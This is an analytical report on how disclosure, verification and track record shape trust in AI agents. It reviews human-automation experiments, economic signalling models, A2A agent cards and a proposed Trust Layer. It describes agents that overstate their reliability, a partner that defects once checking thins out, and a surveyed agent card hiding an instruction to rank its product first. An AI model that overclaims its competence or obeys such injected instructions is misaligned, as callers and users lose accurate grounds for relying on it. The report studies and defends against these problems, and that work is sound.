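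*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) applies the model to a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad.

- **Level 1, goals and current actions.** The display gives the robot's location, its destination, its remaining resources and what it has detected around it.
- **Level 2, reasoning.** The display adds the main factor behind the current plan, such as saving time. In general, this level covers the agent's reasons and the constraints it took into account.
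- **Level 3, predictions and uncertainty.** The display adds when the robot should arrive and what resources it will have used by then. This level also covers the chance of failure and how uncertain the predictions are.

The levels do not have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues note that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely result (level 3).

In this report's terms, level 1 covers goals and intentions. Capability appears mainly at level 3, as the chance that the current plan will succeed. A standing vulnerability that does not affect the current plan does not clearly fit anywhere in the original model, although the 2018 revision includes an agent's limitations and past performance among its predictions.

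The revision also makes disclosure two-way. Suppose an agent reveals that its plan satisfies three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. The operator can tell the agent to ignore that constraint. Without the level 2 information, the operator might never have noticed that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

### Experiments in which people accept or reject a plan

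In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with college students who directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each student completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

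The students made the best decisions with all three levels, both in accepting the agent's good recommendations and in rejecting its bad ones. Their response time and workload did not increase. Their trust in the agent also rose, even though it was wrong 37.5% of the time. The 2018 review suggests that an agent can earn trust in its ability to recognise its own limits by revealing where it is uncertain. The extra trust seems to have done no harm here, since the students also became better at rejecting bad plans.

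Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a similar experiment with a redesigned display that separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Participants again performed best when the display showed everything, and their workload again did not rise, but this time they took longer to respond. Under the reliance rule, that extra reading time counts as part of the effort of checking, so when the stakes are low, a display that improves decisions can still take more time than it is worth.

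Uncertainty information had mixed effects on how people felt about the agents. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies of interfaces based on the model. Trust rose with the amount of information, but adding uncertainty information did not raise it further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), uncertainty information appeared to make an interface less usable, although operators performed better with it, so a designer who went by user satisfaction alone might have removed it.

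In the study of the supply robot, participants monitored the robot while watching a simulated environment for threats. With all three levels, they understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better than with the first two, and they trusted it most. The choice of display accounted for about a tenth of the variation in trust ratings (η² = 0.097). However, participants did not have to accept or overrule the robot's decisions, so the study does not show whether the added trust would have led to better reliance.

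A larger and more recent experiment supports Mercado's main finding. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions in which they chose between two unmanned vehicles. A decision aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw only how the aid weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, they also saw how it made its calculations, including how rain and other conditions would affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload and more trust.

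### When more information made reliance worse

The experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles, had a less encouraging result. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) examined how the amount of information the agent gave affected complacency, the habit of accepting advice without scrutiny. In one version, RoboLeader only announced that it recommended a change. A second version added a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third also gave the information's age, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

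When participants had no other information about the new route, the reason alone made them less complacent and better at choosing routes. Adding the time of the report lowered their performance to about the level seen with no reason, perhaps because they could not tell whether fog reported an hour ago still mattered. Participants also reported more trust in the two versions that led to worse decisions, so choosing a display by its trust ratings would have meant rejecting the one that worked.

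In a second experiment, participants received information about both routes. When RoboLeader gave reasons, people who scored low on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent did better than others. The reasons seem to have hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

Explanations can also make people agree more often whether or not the advice is right. The paper on the 2024 vehicle experiment cites Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) and Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which more transparency biased participants towards accepting advice. Participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, but mostly because they accepted more right advice, not because they rejected more wrong advice. The paper also cites Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), whose participants rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from right advice. This may be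 because people take the presence of reasons as a sign of quality without checking the reasons.

Most of these participants were students, but professionals have had mixed results too. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three studies with licensed crews in nuclear power plant simulators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automatic controls on individual components were doing. Crews responded faster to problems, noticed more deviations and reported lower workload. In the third, an automated system took over whole procedures, and its own displays listed its past and current activities. Crews did no better at achieving their goals than with ordinary displays, and they noticed fewer deviations and verified less information.

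The third study most closely resembles supervising a present-day AI agent, which also carries out a sequence of steps and logs what it did. The crews had more information about the automation, but reading it may have distracted them from the plant.

### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published between 2000 and January 2021. They saw a general trend for people to work better with transparent agents, with the most promising results for people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work. Mental workload increased with transparency in only two experiments. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task. The review did not cover effects on trust.

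Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. It may still have a modest benefit, since ten studies with different tasks and displays may be too few to reveal one. But designers cannot count on Mercado's result holding for a new display.

More generally, people may also have trouble knowing when to rely on AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 measured effects, found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When a person and an AI make different mistakes, someone who always knew which to believe would do better than either alone. On average, people either lack that knowledge or fail to use it.

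### Telling people how reliable the agent is

The most direct way to fit people's reliance to what a system can do is to tell them how reliable it is. As Schwartz and colleagues recount, Fan and colleagues (2008) told participants the reliability of a decision-making agent. The participants trusted the agent more and performed better. Even when the reliability was low, they adapted by using the agent's advice only where it was appropriate.

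Schwartz and colleagues conclude that in this setting transparency matters more for trust than reliability does. That seems too strong. The figure helped because it was true. A false one could presumably have changed people's trust just as easily, and AI agents may give inaccurate figures about themselves.

A reliability figure also affects how closely people read other information about a system. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), described in the 2024 vehicle study, participants learned how reliable a decision aid was before each block of trials. When the aid was less reliable, fuller explanations helped them accept more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice. When it was highly reliable, the explanations did not stop them from accepting wrong advice, and Gegoff and colleagues suspect that they did not read closely enough. Under the reliance rule, some of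 this behavior is reasonable. If an aid is right 95% of the time, an error costs 100 and a check costs 10, the best policy is to skip the check and accept the occasional error.

Users who know only a system's average accuracy still have to guess whether a particular answer is right. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the decision aid therefore told about half the participants whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident on each mission. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, workload or trust, even though participants clearly used them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice.

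Rejecting advice just because the system has low confidence in it is an understandable mistake. Suppose exactly one of two plans is right, and the recommended one has a 60% chance of being right. A user who rejects it and takes the other plan without checking has only a 40% chance of success. Low confidence is a reason to check the advice, and the user should reject it only if the check turns up a problem. Pilots in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) made the same mistake with advice about ice on their aircraft. A display of the system's changing confidence made them less likely to follow the advice blindly, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

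### What builders of multi-agent systems want disclosed

The experiments so far mostly involved one agent with a narrow task and a display that the researchers had designed. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company about what transparency should mean for systems of several language-model agents. All 13 had built such a system to use in their own daily work.

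Several participants wanted ordinary users to know the limits of a system's abilities. One said companies announce everything a product can do but very rarely what it cannot. As developers, participants wanted far more detail: what information each agent had when it made a decision, what it fetched, why it chose a particular tool and what the agents passed to one another. One thought it was too early to build much of this for end users. Another said developers usually start thinking about transparency only when something goes wrong.

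One participant described a test in which models estimated their confidence in each reply. The team considered letting users see only replies above a confidence percentage they chose. This setting would come close to applying the reliance rule, since a user for whom a mistake is ten times as bad as having to check a reply would choose 90%. It would work only if replies marked 90% were right about 90% of the time. Even then, users couldn't check the lower-confidence replies because they would never see them.

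The "catch-22" in the title comes from a participant who thought transparency was essential for long-term trust but did not win over early adopters. In this participant's view, early adopters first want proof that the system works, and ask for transparency once they have begun to depend on it. If so, people form habits of relying on the system before they have the information to judge how much to rely on it. Naik and colleagues learned from interviews what 13 builders at one company want, but did not test whether any of these disclosures improves how people rely on AI.

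### Disclosures that lowered cooperation and trust

Some experiments have found that honest disclosure makes people less willing to deal with an AI system or with someone who uses one. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a bot, and some were told the truth about which it was while others were misled. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. Participants stayed biased against bots even after many rounds in which the bot played cooperatively.

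In thirteen experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025, *The transparency dilemma*) found that people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI, including professors, analysts and investment funds, earned less trust than those that said nothing. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a sense that work done with AI is less legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among evaluators with a favourable view of technology. Evaluators trusted people even less when somebody else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves.

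Both results challenge the idea that openness generally builds trust. They matter to the view in this section because "I am a bot" and "I used AI" give the listener almost no information about reliability. The bot did not disclose its decision rule, and someone who admits to using AI has not said whether the work is any good. The reliance rule needs a value for *p*, and people who receive only a label have to guess it from their preconceptions.

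The bot experiment looks like a case of under-trust. The bots were good partners, and participants who held back from them gave up points that both sides could have earned. Any argument for disclosure there would have to rest on something other than reliance, such as people's right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. Schilke and Reimann's result is harder to judge, because lower trust in someone who uses AI is appropriate if the AI made the work worse and unfair if it did not. Either way, the result creates a practical problem, because people have a reason to hide their use of AI if silence earns more trust than disclosure.

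### Telling a useful fall in trust from a harmful one

Whether lower trust counts as a failure depends on what disclosure was meant to achieve. A company that sells an agent loses business when customers use it less. Someone who values openness because it makes cooperation possible will regret any cooperation that lower trust prevents. On the calibration view, a fall in trust is a success if people had been relying on the system more than it deserved, and a failure otherwise. A trust questionnaire does not measure whether their earlier reliance was excessive.

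An invented example shows what else a researcher would need to measure. A decision aid advises on 100 tasks and is right on 75. As in the vehicle experiments, each task has two options, so a person who rejects wrong advice gets the task right.

| | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | All advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 66 | 13 | 79 | 78 |
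| After disclosure A | 72 | 19 | 91 | 78 |
| After disclosure B | 66 | 5 | 71 | 86 |

Disclosure A makes people rely on the aid much more without improving their decisions. Disclosure B makes them rely on it less, and they get eight more tasks right. A would look better if judged by the total amount of advice accepted, so seeing that B is better requires separate counts for right and wrong advice.

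Those counts have to come from what people do. Israelsen and Ahmed argue that designers should aim to calibrate users' behaviour rather than their trust, citing work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust without a matching change in their behaviour. A full comparison would also include the time people spend reading and checking, since a user who catches every error by checking everything may still be wasting effort.

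It also helps to test the same disclosure on a good system and a bad one. An informative disclosure should increase the difference in how much people rely on the two, while one that lowers reliance on both equally has only put people off. Schilke and Reimann's question could be tested the same way, by having evaluators judge good and bad AI-assisted work with and without a statement that AI had helped. If the statement lowered trust in both equally, it would penalize people for being honest without helping evaluators tell good work from bad.

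## The view that claims earn trust only when they can be checked

A disclosure helps a caller (the agent or person handing over a task) tell good agents from bad ones only if the bad ones cannot easily make the same disclosure. The registry entry in the contract case, which advertised a skill in summarising indemnification clauses, failed this condition because an agent that really had the skill would have published the same entry. Economists have studied this problem in markets for used cars, insurance and labour, and Mittal applies their results to AI agents.

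### Claims that cost nothing to make

Suppose three agents offer to summarise clauses, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. A caller that knew these figures would pay 90 cents a summary to the first, 70 to the second and 50 to the third. But each provider can write whatever it likes in the registry. If callers paid 90 cents to any agent that claimed 0.9, all three would claim it. Callers would learn to ignore the claim and pay every agent the average, 70 cents.

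Economists call messages of this kind "cheap talk" because they cost nothing to send and nobody verifies them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard model in 1982, in which such messages can still carry some information if the sender and receiver want partly the same thing. But an agent selling its services wants callers to think as highly of it as possible, whatever its real quality, so its messages carry no information. Mittal proves this by noting that if one message earned a higher price than another, every agent sending the lower-priced one would switch, so no two messages can earn different prices.

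A company that runs both the planner and the summarising agent has less reason to worry that the agent will oversell itself, because nobody would gain from it. The agent may still be wrong about its own competence, as language models often are.

Paying everyone the average also drives out the better agents, an effect George Akerlof described in 1970 using the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car that looks like a good one. Suppose each provider could sell its summaries elsewhere, to regular customers who know its work, for 5 cents less than they are worth. The best agent could then get 85 cents elsewhere, so it leaves the registry, where callers pay 70. The average among the remaining two is 0.6, so callers lower their price to 60 cents, and the middle agent leaves for the 65 cents it can get elsewhere, which leaves callers with only the worst agent.

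Mittal describes a second way the same result can occur, without any provider leaving. Suppose a provider could raise its agent's reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 by spending another 15 cents on each summary. Callers would value the improvement at 40 cents, so both sides could gain. But callers cannot see the improvement, and a provider that pays for it gets the same fee as one that does not, so no provider pays and all the agents end up at 0.5.

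This is a worst case. If the best agent could get only 65 cents elsewhere, it would stay and accept 70. The second route also assumes callers never find out which agents did good work, but real callers catch some errors.

### When silence gives an agent away

The outcome reverses if callers can verify any published reliability figure at no cost, so that providers can stay silent but cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers may then reveal everything even if no rule requires it. With the same three agents, the process runs as follows.

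1. All three stay silent, and callers pay each of them 70 cents.
2. The agent at 0.9 publishes its figure and gets 90 cents.
3. Callers now know that a silent agent has a reliability of 0.7 or 0.5, so they pay silent agents 60 cents. The agent at 0.7 publishes its figure and gets 70.
4. Only the agent at 0.5 is still silent. Callers can work out why, and pay it 50 cents.

Economists call this unravelling. It starts, as the lemons market does, with the best agent being paid only an average price, but here that agent can get a better price without leaving the registry.

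Unravelling depends on several conditions that agent markets often lack. The most basic is that no provider can publish a false figure and get away with it. If the weakest agent can claim 0.9 without consequence, the figures again can't be trusted.

Proof must also be cheap enough for agents to gain by publishing it. Suppose a verifiable test adds 15 cents to the cost of each summary. If all the agents start out silent, the best one still gains by publishing, since it keeps 75 cents instead of 70. The middle agent would then keep only 55 cents by publishing, less than the 60 it gets by staying silent, so it stays silent and the weakest agent can do the same without being identified as the weakest. If the test added 35 cents, even the best agent would stay silent.

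Callers also have to know whether an agent that publishes no result has been tested. Suppose there are two agents at each level of reliability, and only one of each pair has been tested. The tested agents at 0.9 and 0.7 publish their results, but the tested agent at 0.5 does not. Callers cannot tell it from the three untested agents, so they pay all four the average of 65 cents per summary. The tested agent at 0.5 therefore earns 15 cents more per summary than it would if it published its result. A provider that expects a bad score has even less reason to run a test.

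Some callers may not treat missing figures as a bad sign. A planner that assumes the category average whenever an agent's figures are missing will keep paying agents that publish nothing 70 cents, however many good agents have published theirs.

Unravelling also requires callers to agree on what counts as good news. All callers prefer higher reliability, but they do not all prefer the same goal. An agent that slants its contract summaries to protect the indemnifying party helps one side and harms the other, so a caller cannot infer from the agent's silence which side it favours. Unravelling therefore reveals capabilities better than goals.

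### Making a false claim expensive

A person or AI system that cannot check a claim directly may still learn something from the effort or money the other side was willing to spend to make it. The classic example of this signalling is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which an employer can infer from a degree that a candidate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful. The inference works only if completing the degree takes more effort or money for a weak candidate than for a strong one.

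In screening, the uninformed side makes the first move. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 how an insurer can offer a set of policies from which careful and careless customers choose differently. A planner that gives a new agent a trial task is also screening.

The same reasoning applies to what companies publish about their aims. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a developer's statement of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent. To do so, it would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct, and a company can publish principles without changing anything it does. Agreeing to an independent audit is harder to fake. Rosenstock also notes that if a signal is too burdensome, it may be incompatible with commercial success, and then even well-meaning companies will not send it. A misleading signal need not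 come from bad intentions, just as the agent in the contract case may have believed its own listing.

### What an agent card contains

The A2A protocol's agent cards are the closest thing agents have to a shared format for such claims. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developers' guide on the website of the foundation that hosts the protocol, dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. An agent publishes its card at a fixed address on its web domain, where other agents can fetch it before deciding whether to send it work. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in the card, eight of them required.

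| Fields | What a caller learns | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description, version | The agent's name, purpose and release number | Yes |
| Supported interfaces | The addresses and message formats for reaching it | Yes |
| Capabilities | Which optional features of the protocol it supports | Yes |
| Default input modes, default output modes | The types of data it takes and returns | Yes |
| Skills | A name, description and keywords for each skill, sometimes with sample requests | Yes |
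| Provider | The organisation behind the agent | No |
| Documentation address, icon address | Where to find further documents and a logo | No |
| Security schemes, security requirements | How callers must identify themselves | No |
| Signatures | Cryptographic signatures on the card | No |

None of these fields covers reliability, known weaknesses, plans or goals. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the same schema, confirms this for each part of a skill. It describes skills as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the schema has no field for a probability. Callers who log in can request an extended card, which follows the same schema and so has the same gaps.

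The "capabilities" field covers features such as streaming partial results or sending a notification when a task progresses, rather than what an agent can do and how reliably. Ghumare treats these entries as binding promises. If a card does not list notifications, for example, the agent must answer a request for them with a specific error. A caller would discover a false claim to support streaming the first time they tried to use it. The claim to summarise indemnification clauses cannot be tested this way, and Ghumare calls the sample requests in the skills field "closer to product copy than to documentation". The protocol does not define what a skill description means, so callers usually need a language model or their own rules to match a task to an agent.

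A2A is designed on the assumption that an agent's model, tools, memory and internal plan stay hidden from the agents that give it tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the protocol also does not cover the legal relationship between the two organisations. The protocol itself therefore sets no penalty for a false card.

A provider that wanted to disclose more could state a weakness in the free-text description or link to a test report from the documentation address. The schema also accepts extensions with their own parameters, so a version 1.0 card could include a reliability figure. But as long as the standard form has no field for that figure, callers have no reason to be suspicious when a card omits it, and unravelling does not start.

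### The cards on the public web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 index of the web and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. This figure counts public cards at the standard address, not A2A agents. Companies can also share cards through private registries or configure the connection directly, and the probe may have missed cards on subdomains. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

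Two annotators read all 310 cards and labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They agreed on 300 labels before discussing them, and all ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. The malicious card mixed ordinary marketing text with an instruction to make its product the top recommendation.

The labels do not show how many cards were misleading, because the annotators judged only the text and nobody tested the agents. A card could be labeled benign while listing a skill its agent lacks. The listing in the contract case made no extravagant claims, so it would probably have been labeled benign.

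Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort manipulations of cards into those that steer the choice of agent, those that misdescribe what an agent can do and those that evade automated checks. They count unsupported performance figures among the signs of steering. That is reasonable, but if an honest provider writes "91% accurate" in its description, with no standard place for the evidence, its card looks more manipulative than one that gives no figure.

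They also had nine language models screen the cards. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the annotators, catching 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagging 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged almost half of the benign cards, which would make it useless for deciding which agents to admit. A careful reader can notice an instruction buried in a description, or a weather agent that offers to handle cryptocurrency, but cannot tell from the card whether a plausible claim is true.

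A signature does not help with that either. To sign a card, the provider's software puts the text into a standard form and computes a signature from it with a private key. The caller's software then uses the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If an impostor copies a trusted card and changes only the address for sending work, the check fails. But signing is optional, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* the specification only recommends that callers verify signatures when a card has them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues do not report how many of the 310 cards were signed.

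As Ghumare stresses in the second part of the guide, a caller who has verified a signature still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with any work. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the content is accurate. The provider in the contract case could have signed its listing and the summary would have been just as wrong, though the provider would have found it harder to deny the claim afterwards.

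### The Trust Layer

The Trust Layer, which Mittal proposed in June 2026, would add the missing information and a way to check it. It would sit above A2A and MCP without replacing either. Agents that didn't use it could still take jobs, but callers would start them at a cautious default level of trust.

The provider first attaches a capability descriptor to each skill, which is the fuller registry entry described earlier, with its conditions and expiry date. The reliability figure alone would still be a claim that others can't check. The evidence field matters most because it identifies the evaluation, its date and the number of samples, so that others can repeat the test. Mittal wants the descriptor to be as small as possible, because the formats that researchers designed for web services in the 2000s demanded so much detail that few people used them.

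Before handing over the real contract, the planner can set the agent a challenge by asking it to summarize a clause whose correct summary the planner already has. Mittal estimates that this adds at most one extra call for each new pairing of agent and task. That looks too low, because one correct answer proves little. A planner would need several challenges, and somebody has to write them so that the agent cannot tell them from real work.

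Attestation lets callers rely on one independent test instead of each running their own. The tester records its signed result in a public log that accepts new entries but allows no deletions.

Reputation covers what happens after the agent gets the job. If a later check confirms or contradicts the summary, the result goes into the agent's record. An agent also inherits some of the standing of trusted agents that vouch for it. When the model version changes, the earlier evidence no longer counts and the agent must be tested again. This safeguard works best when the provider announces the change, because otherwise callers will notice only once the answers get worse.

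### When overclaiming stops paying

The Trust Layer can deter weak agents from pretending to be strong only if the cost of keeping up the pretence (*c*) exceeds the gain from overclaiming (*g*), which Mittal writes as *c* > *g*.

With the earlier prices, callers pay 90 cents to an agent they believe to be strong and 50 cents to one they believe to be weak, so *g* is 40. Suppose earning an attestation costs a strong agent 10 cents per summary. A weak agent pays the same 10 plus an extra amount *c*, because it has to rent a better model for the test or keep retaking it until it passes by luck. If it fakes the attestation, it keeps 90 − 10 − *c*. If it is honest, it keeps 50. Faking therefore earns it less than honesty when *c* exceeds 30. If the test cost a strong agent nothing, *c* would have to exceed 40, which is Mittal's simpler condition.

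The strong agent must also find the test worthwhile. If the test cost 45 cents per summary, a strong agent would keep 45 cents with the attestation and 50 without it, so it would not take the test. Callers then could not recognise it as strong, even though no weak agent could fake the result.

These costs are per summary, but a weak agent may need to cheat only once. If it spends an extra $20 on a better model for the day of the test and then sells 1,000 summaries under the attestation, its *c* is 2 cents, far below 30. A shorter expiry date helps because the agent has to cheat more often, but most of the deterrence probably has to come from reputation.

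Mittal estimates that reputation adds roughly δ/(1 − δ) × *p* × *g* to *c*, where *p* is the chance that callers detect the overclaim in any one period and δ is the value the provider places on a dollar in the next period relative to a dollar now. With δ at 0.9, the expected loss is 9 × *p* × *g*, which exceeds the gain *g* if callers detect overclaiming in more than about 11% of periods. That threshold is modest for errors that come to light quickly, but harder to meet for confident-wrong answers, which produce no warning, and for agents that can re-register under a new name. Mittal accepts that perhaps no protocol can solve the problem when callers cannot check the work or agents can discard their identities.

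The economic model is also somewhat at odds with the failure it is meant to explain. It assumes that each provider knows whether its agent is strong or weak, but a confident-wrong agent reports a mistaken belief in good faith. The threat of losing money does not correct a mistake that nobody has noticed, though it can still lead a provider to test its agent before listing it. A caller's challenge works the same way on a sincere agent as on a dishonest one, so for honest mistakes the tests in the Trust Layer matter more than the penalties.

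### Checking along a chain

Small errors add up when agents delegate to other agents. In the earlier example, three agents that are each right 85% of the time give a correct final answer only about 61% of the time. Mittal calculates that if a check after each step catches half the errors and somebody corrects them, each agent's error rate falls from 15% to 7.5%, and the chain is right about 79% of the time (0.925 × 0.925 × 0.925).

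Both results assume that the agents fail independently. A planner can avoid this assumption by adding up the error rates, since the chance that at least one step fails is never greater than their sum. The chain with checks is then right at least 77.5% of the time, and the chain without them at least 55%. These lower bounds apply to the whole class of tasks, and the planner cannot use them to determine whether the summary it has just received is correct.

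The Trust Layer is an untested proposal. Mittal simulated providers choosing whether to invest in reliability and what to advertise, but the simulation used no language models, and Mittal assumed reliabilities of 0.55 for weak agents and 0.92 for strong ones. Without checks, the share of providers that invested fell almost to zero within a few rounds. With the Trust Layer, about 58% invested, and overclaiming fell sharply when *c* passed *g*. As Mittal acknowledges, these results show only that the model behaves as the proofs predict.

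One of the simulation's comparisons also makes the proposal look better than it should. A chain of five agents is right about 5% of the time in the unchecked market and more than 80% of the time under the Trust Layer, but only the Trust Layer chain has a check after every step. With the same checks, the unchecked market's five weaker agents would be right about 28% of the time. Without checks, the Trust Layer's five stronger agents would be right about 66% of the time. Better agents therefore account for most of the improvement. The rest comes from checking each step, which a planner could do without a Trust Layer.

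### Whether the attester deserves trust

Attestation may only move the problem, because a planner that cannot judge the summarising agent may also be unable to judge the company that certified it, especially if the agent's provider paid for the certificate. Mittal takes this objection seriously because the web has already had a similar problem. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to verify websites' identities, and attackers have compromised some of those authorities.

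The reply is that an attester should publish the benchmark, the settings that fix any random choices, and a signed transcript of the answers. Anyone can then rerun the test and expose an invented result. Mittal compares this to Certificate Transparency, a system that publishes web certificates in open logs so that people can detect false ones.

The reply also limits how much depends on the attester. A caller that trusts no attester can go back to setting its own challenges and learning from experience, though this is slower and costs more. An attester could put up a deposit that goes to a harmed caller if a rerun shows that the attester inflated a score. Callers can also compare attestations with their own results. If agents certified at 0.9 are right in only 70 of a caller's 100 jobs, the caller should stop relying on whoever certified them.

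This last safeguard keeps the argument from being circular, because it relies on what the caller has seen for itself rather than on another authority. It works for a caller that has many jobs and can recognise a wrong answer. The planner in the contract case could not recognise one, so it would have recorded the bad summary as a success and credited the attester.

Mittal also concedes that a colluding provider and attester can profit until callers have gathered enough results to notice, and that rerunning a test exposes invented scores but not a biased choice of questions. For example, an attester could test a summarising agent only on short contracts and report the result truthfully.

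Publishing the test creates another difficulty, because a provider can then train its agent on the questions. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then outsiders cannot repeat the test and have to take the attester's word. An attester could publish each set of questions after using it and write new ones for the next round, though this would reduce the savings that made attestation attractive.

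The reply is weakest for claims about goals. A tester can rerun a set of clauses with known summaries and get a comparable score. There is no similar benchmark for whether an agent will put its client's interests first when doing so would earn its operator less, so callers would have to rely mainly on the attester's judgement.

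## The view that record and accountability matter more than disclosure

On the fourth view, AI agents should earn trust through a good record and a clear answer to who is liable for their mistakes. People often hire an accountant on this basis, without reading anything the firm publishes about itself. They know that earlier work went well and whom to pursue if the next job goes badly. Similarly, a planner that has received 200 good contract summaries from an agent has better evidence of the agent's reliability than an agent card offers. If a named company must also pay for a bad summary, the planner's client has some protection when that evidence misleads.

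### Deception and secrecy

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that deception is the real threat to trust and that secrecy often does it no harm. Close relatives trust each other without revealing all their finances, and patients confide in doctors because they expect the doctors to keep what they hear private. In her view, more openness does not stop people from lying and may make them less honest. For example, a head teacher who expects a reference to become public may write something bland. Openness can also overwhelm readers with material they have no way to sort.

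O'Neill recommends active checking instead. People place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source, question that source, and see over time whether its claims prove true and it keeps its promises. By this standard, a planner can judge an agent much better from its last fifty summaries, with a known company responsible for them, than from a registry listing.

Her evidence that openness has failed is weaker than her argument. She observes that reported trust fell in the same years that British institutions were publishing far more about themselves. But she also doubts that opinion polls measure trust, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants are still annoyed when hospitals delay their operations. If polls don't measure trust, they cannot show that it fell or that transparency failed to restore it.

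The argument also does not cover part of the problem with AI agents. O'Neill does not count honest mistakes as deception, even when people sincerely take on tasks beyond their competence. The agent in the contract case was confident but wrong in this way, so a campaign against deception would not have helped the planner, though a record of the agent's earlier errors might have.

When people have a choice, O'Neill prefers to judge their trust by what they do rather than by what they tell pollsters. Someone who really mistrusts tap water boils it or buys bottled water. Two later studies measure trust in a similar way, by how much a party spends on checking.

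### Trust as checking less often

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, start from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A tit-for-tat player has to find out what its partner did in each round, and game theorists usually assume that this takes no resources. Han and colleagues argue that it can take a lot of resources when the partner is an AI system whose workings the user cannot see.

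They therefore add a trusting strategy. It plays tit-for-tat until its partner has made three more cooperative moves than defections. After that, it cooperates and checks only randomly chosen rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat.

In the standard case, each player gets 1 point a round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Each check deducts 0.25 points. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players check every round and finish with 37.5 points each. Two trusting players check the first three rounds and about a quarter of the rest, and finish with about 46 points each.

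The danger is a partner that cooperates until checks become less frequent and then defects for good. If the trusting player checks a quarter of the rounds, this defector goes undetected for about four rounds and ends with roughly 10 points, far fewer than the 46 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. If the trusting player checks only one round in 50, the defector ends with about 64 points, compared with 49 for cooperating. Continuing to check occasionally therefore provides most of the protection.

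Han and colleagues then modelled a population of 100 players who tend to copy successful strategies. Trusting cooperation was the most common strategy as long as each check reduced a player's payoff by no more than about 0.3. When the reduction was much larger, players who always defect took over. The best rate of checking was somewhere between constantly and almost never. Trust-based strategies usually increased cooperation in the population, but they decreased it when checks reduced payoffs only slightly and trusting players rarely made them.

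The model contains no actual people or AI systems, and it assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which did not hold for the planner in the contract case. Han and colleagues still recommend making an AI system's activities transparent to users or expert auditors, because this disclosure makes its conduct easier to check.

### An experiment on trust between language models

Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust between language models by what they pay to check one another. Four agents, A to D, play a series of escape games. The exit password has four parts, and each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle that supplies one part. For the other puzzles, it sees which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

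- pass
- pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it independently
- volunteer a password, which frees every surviving agent if it is right and kills the volunteer if it is wrong.

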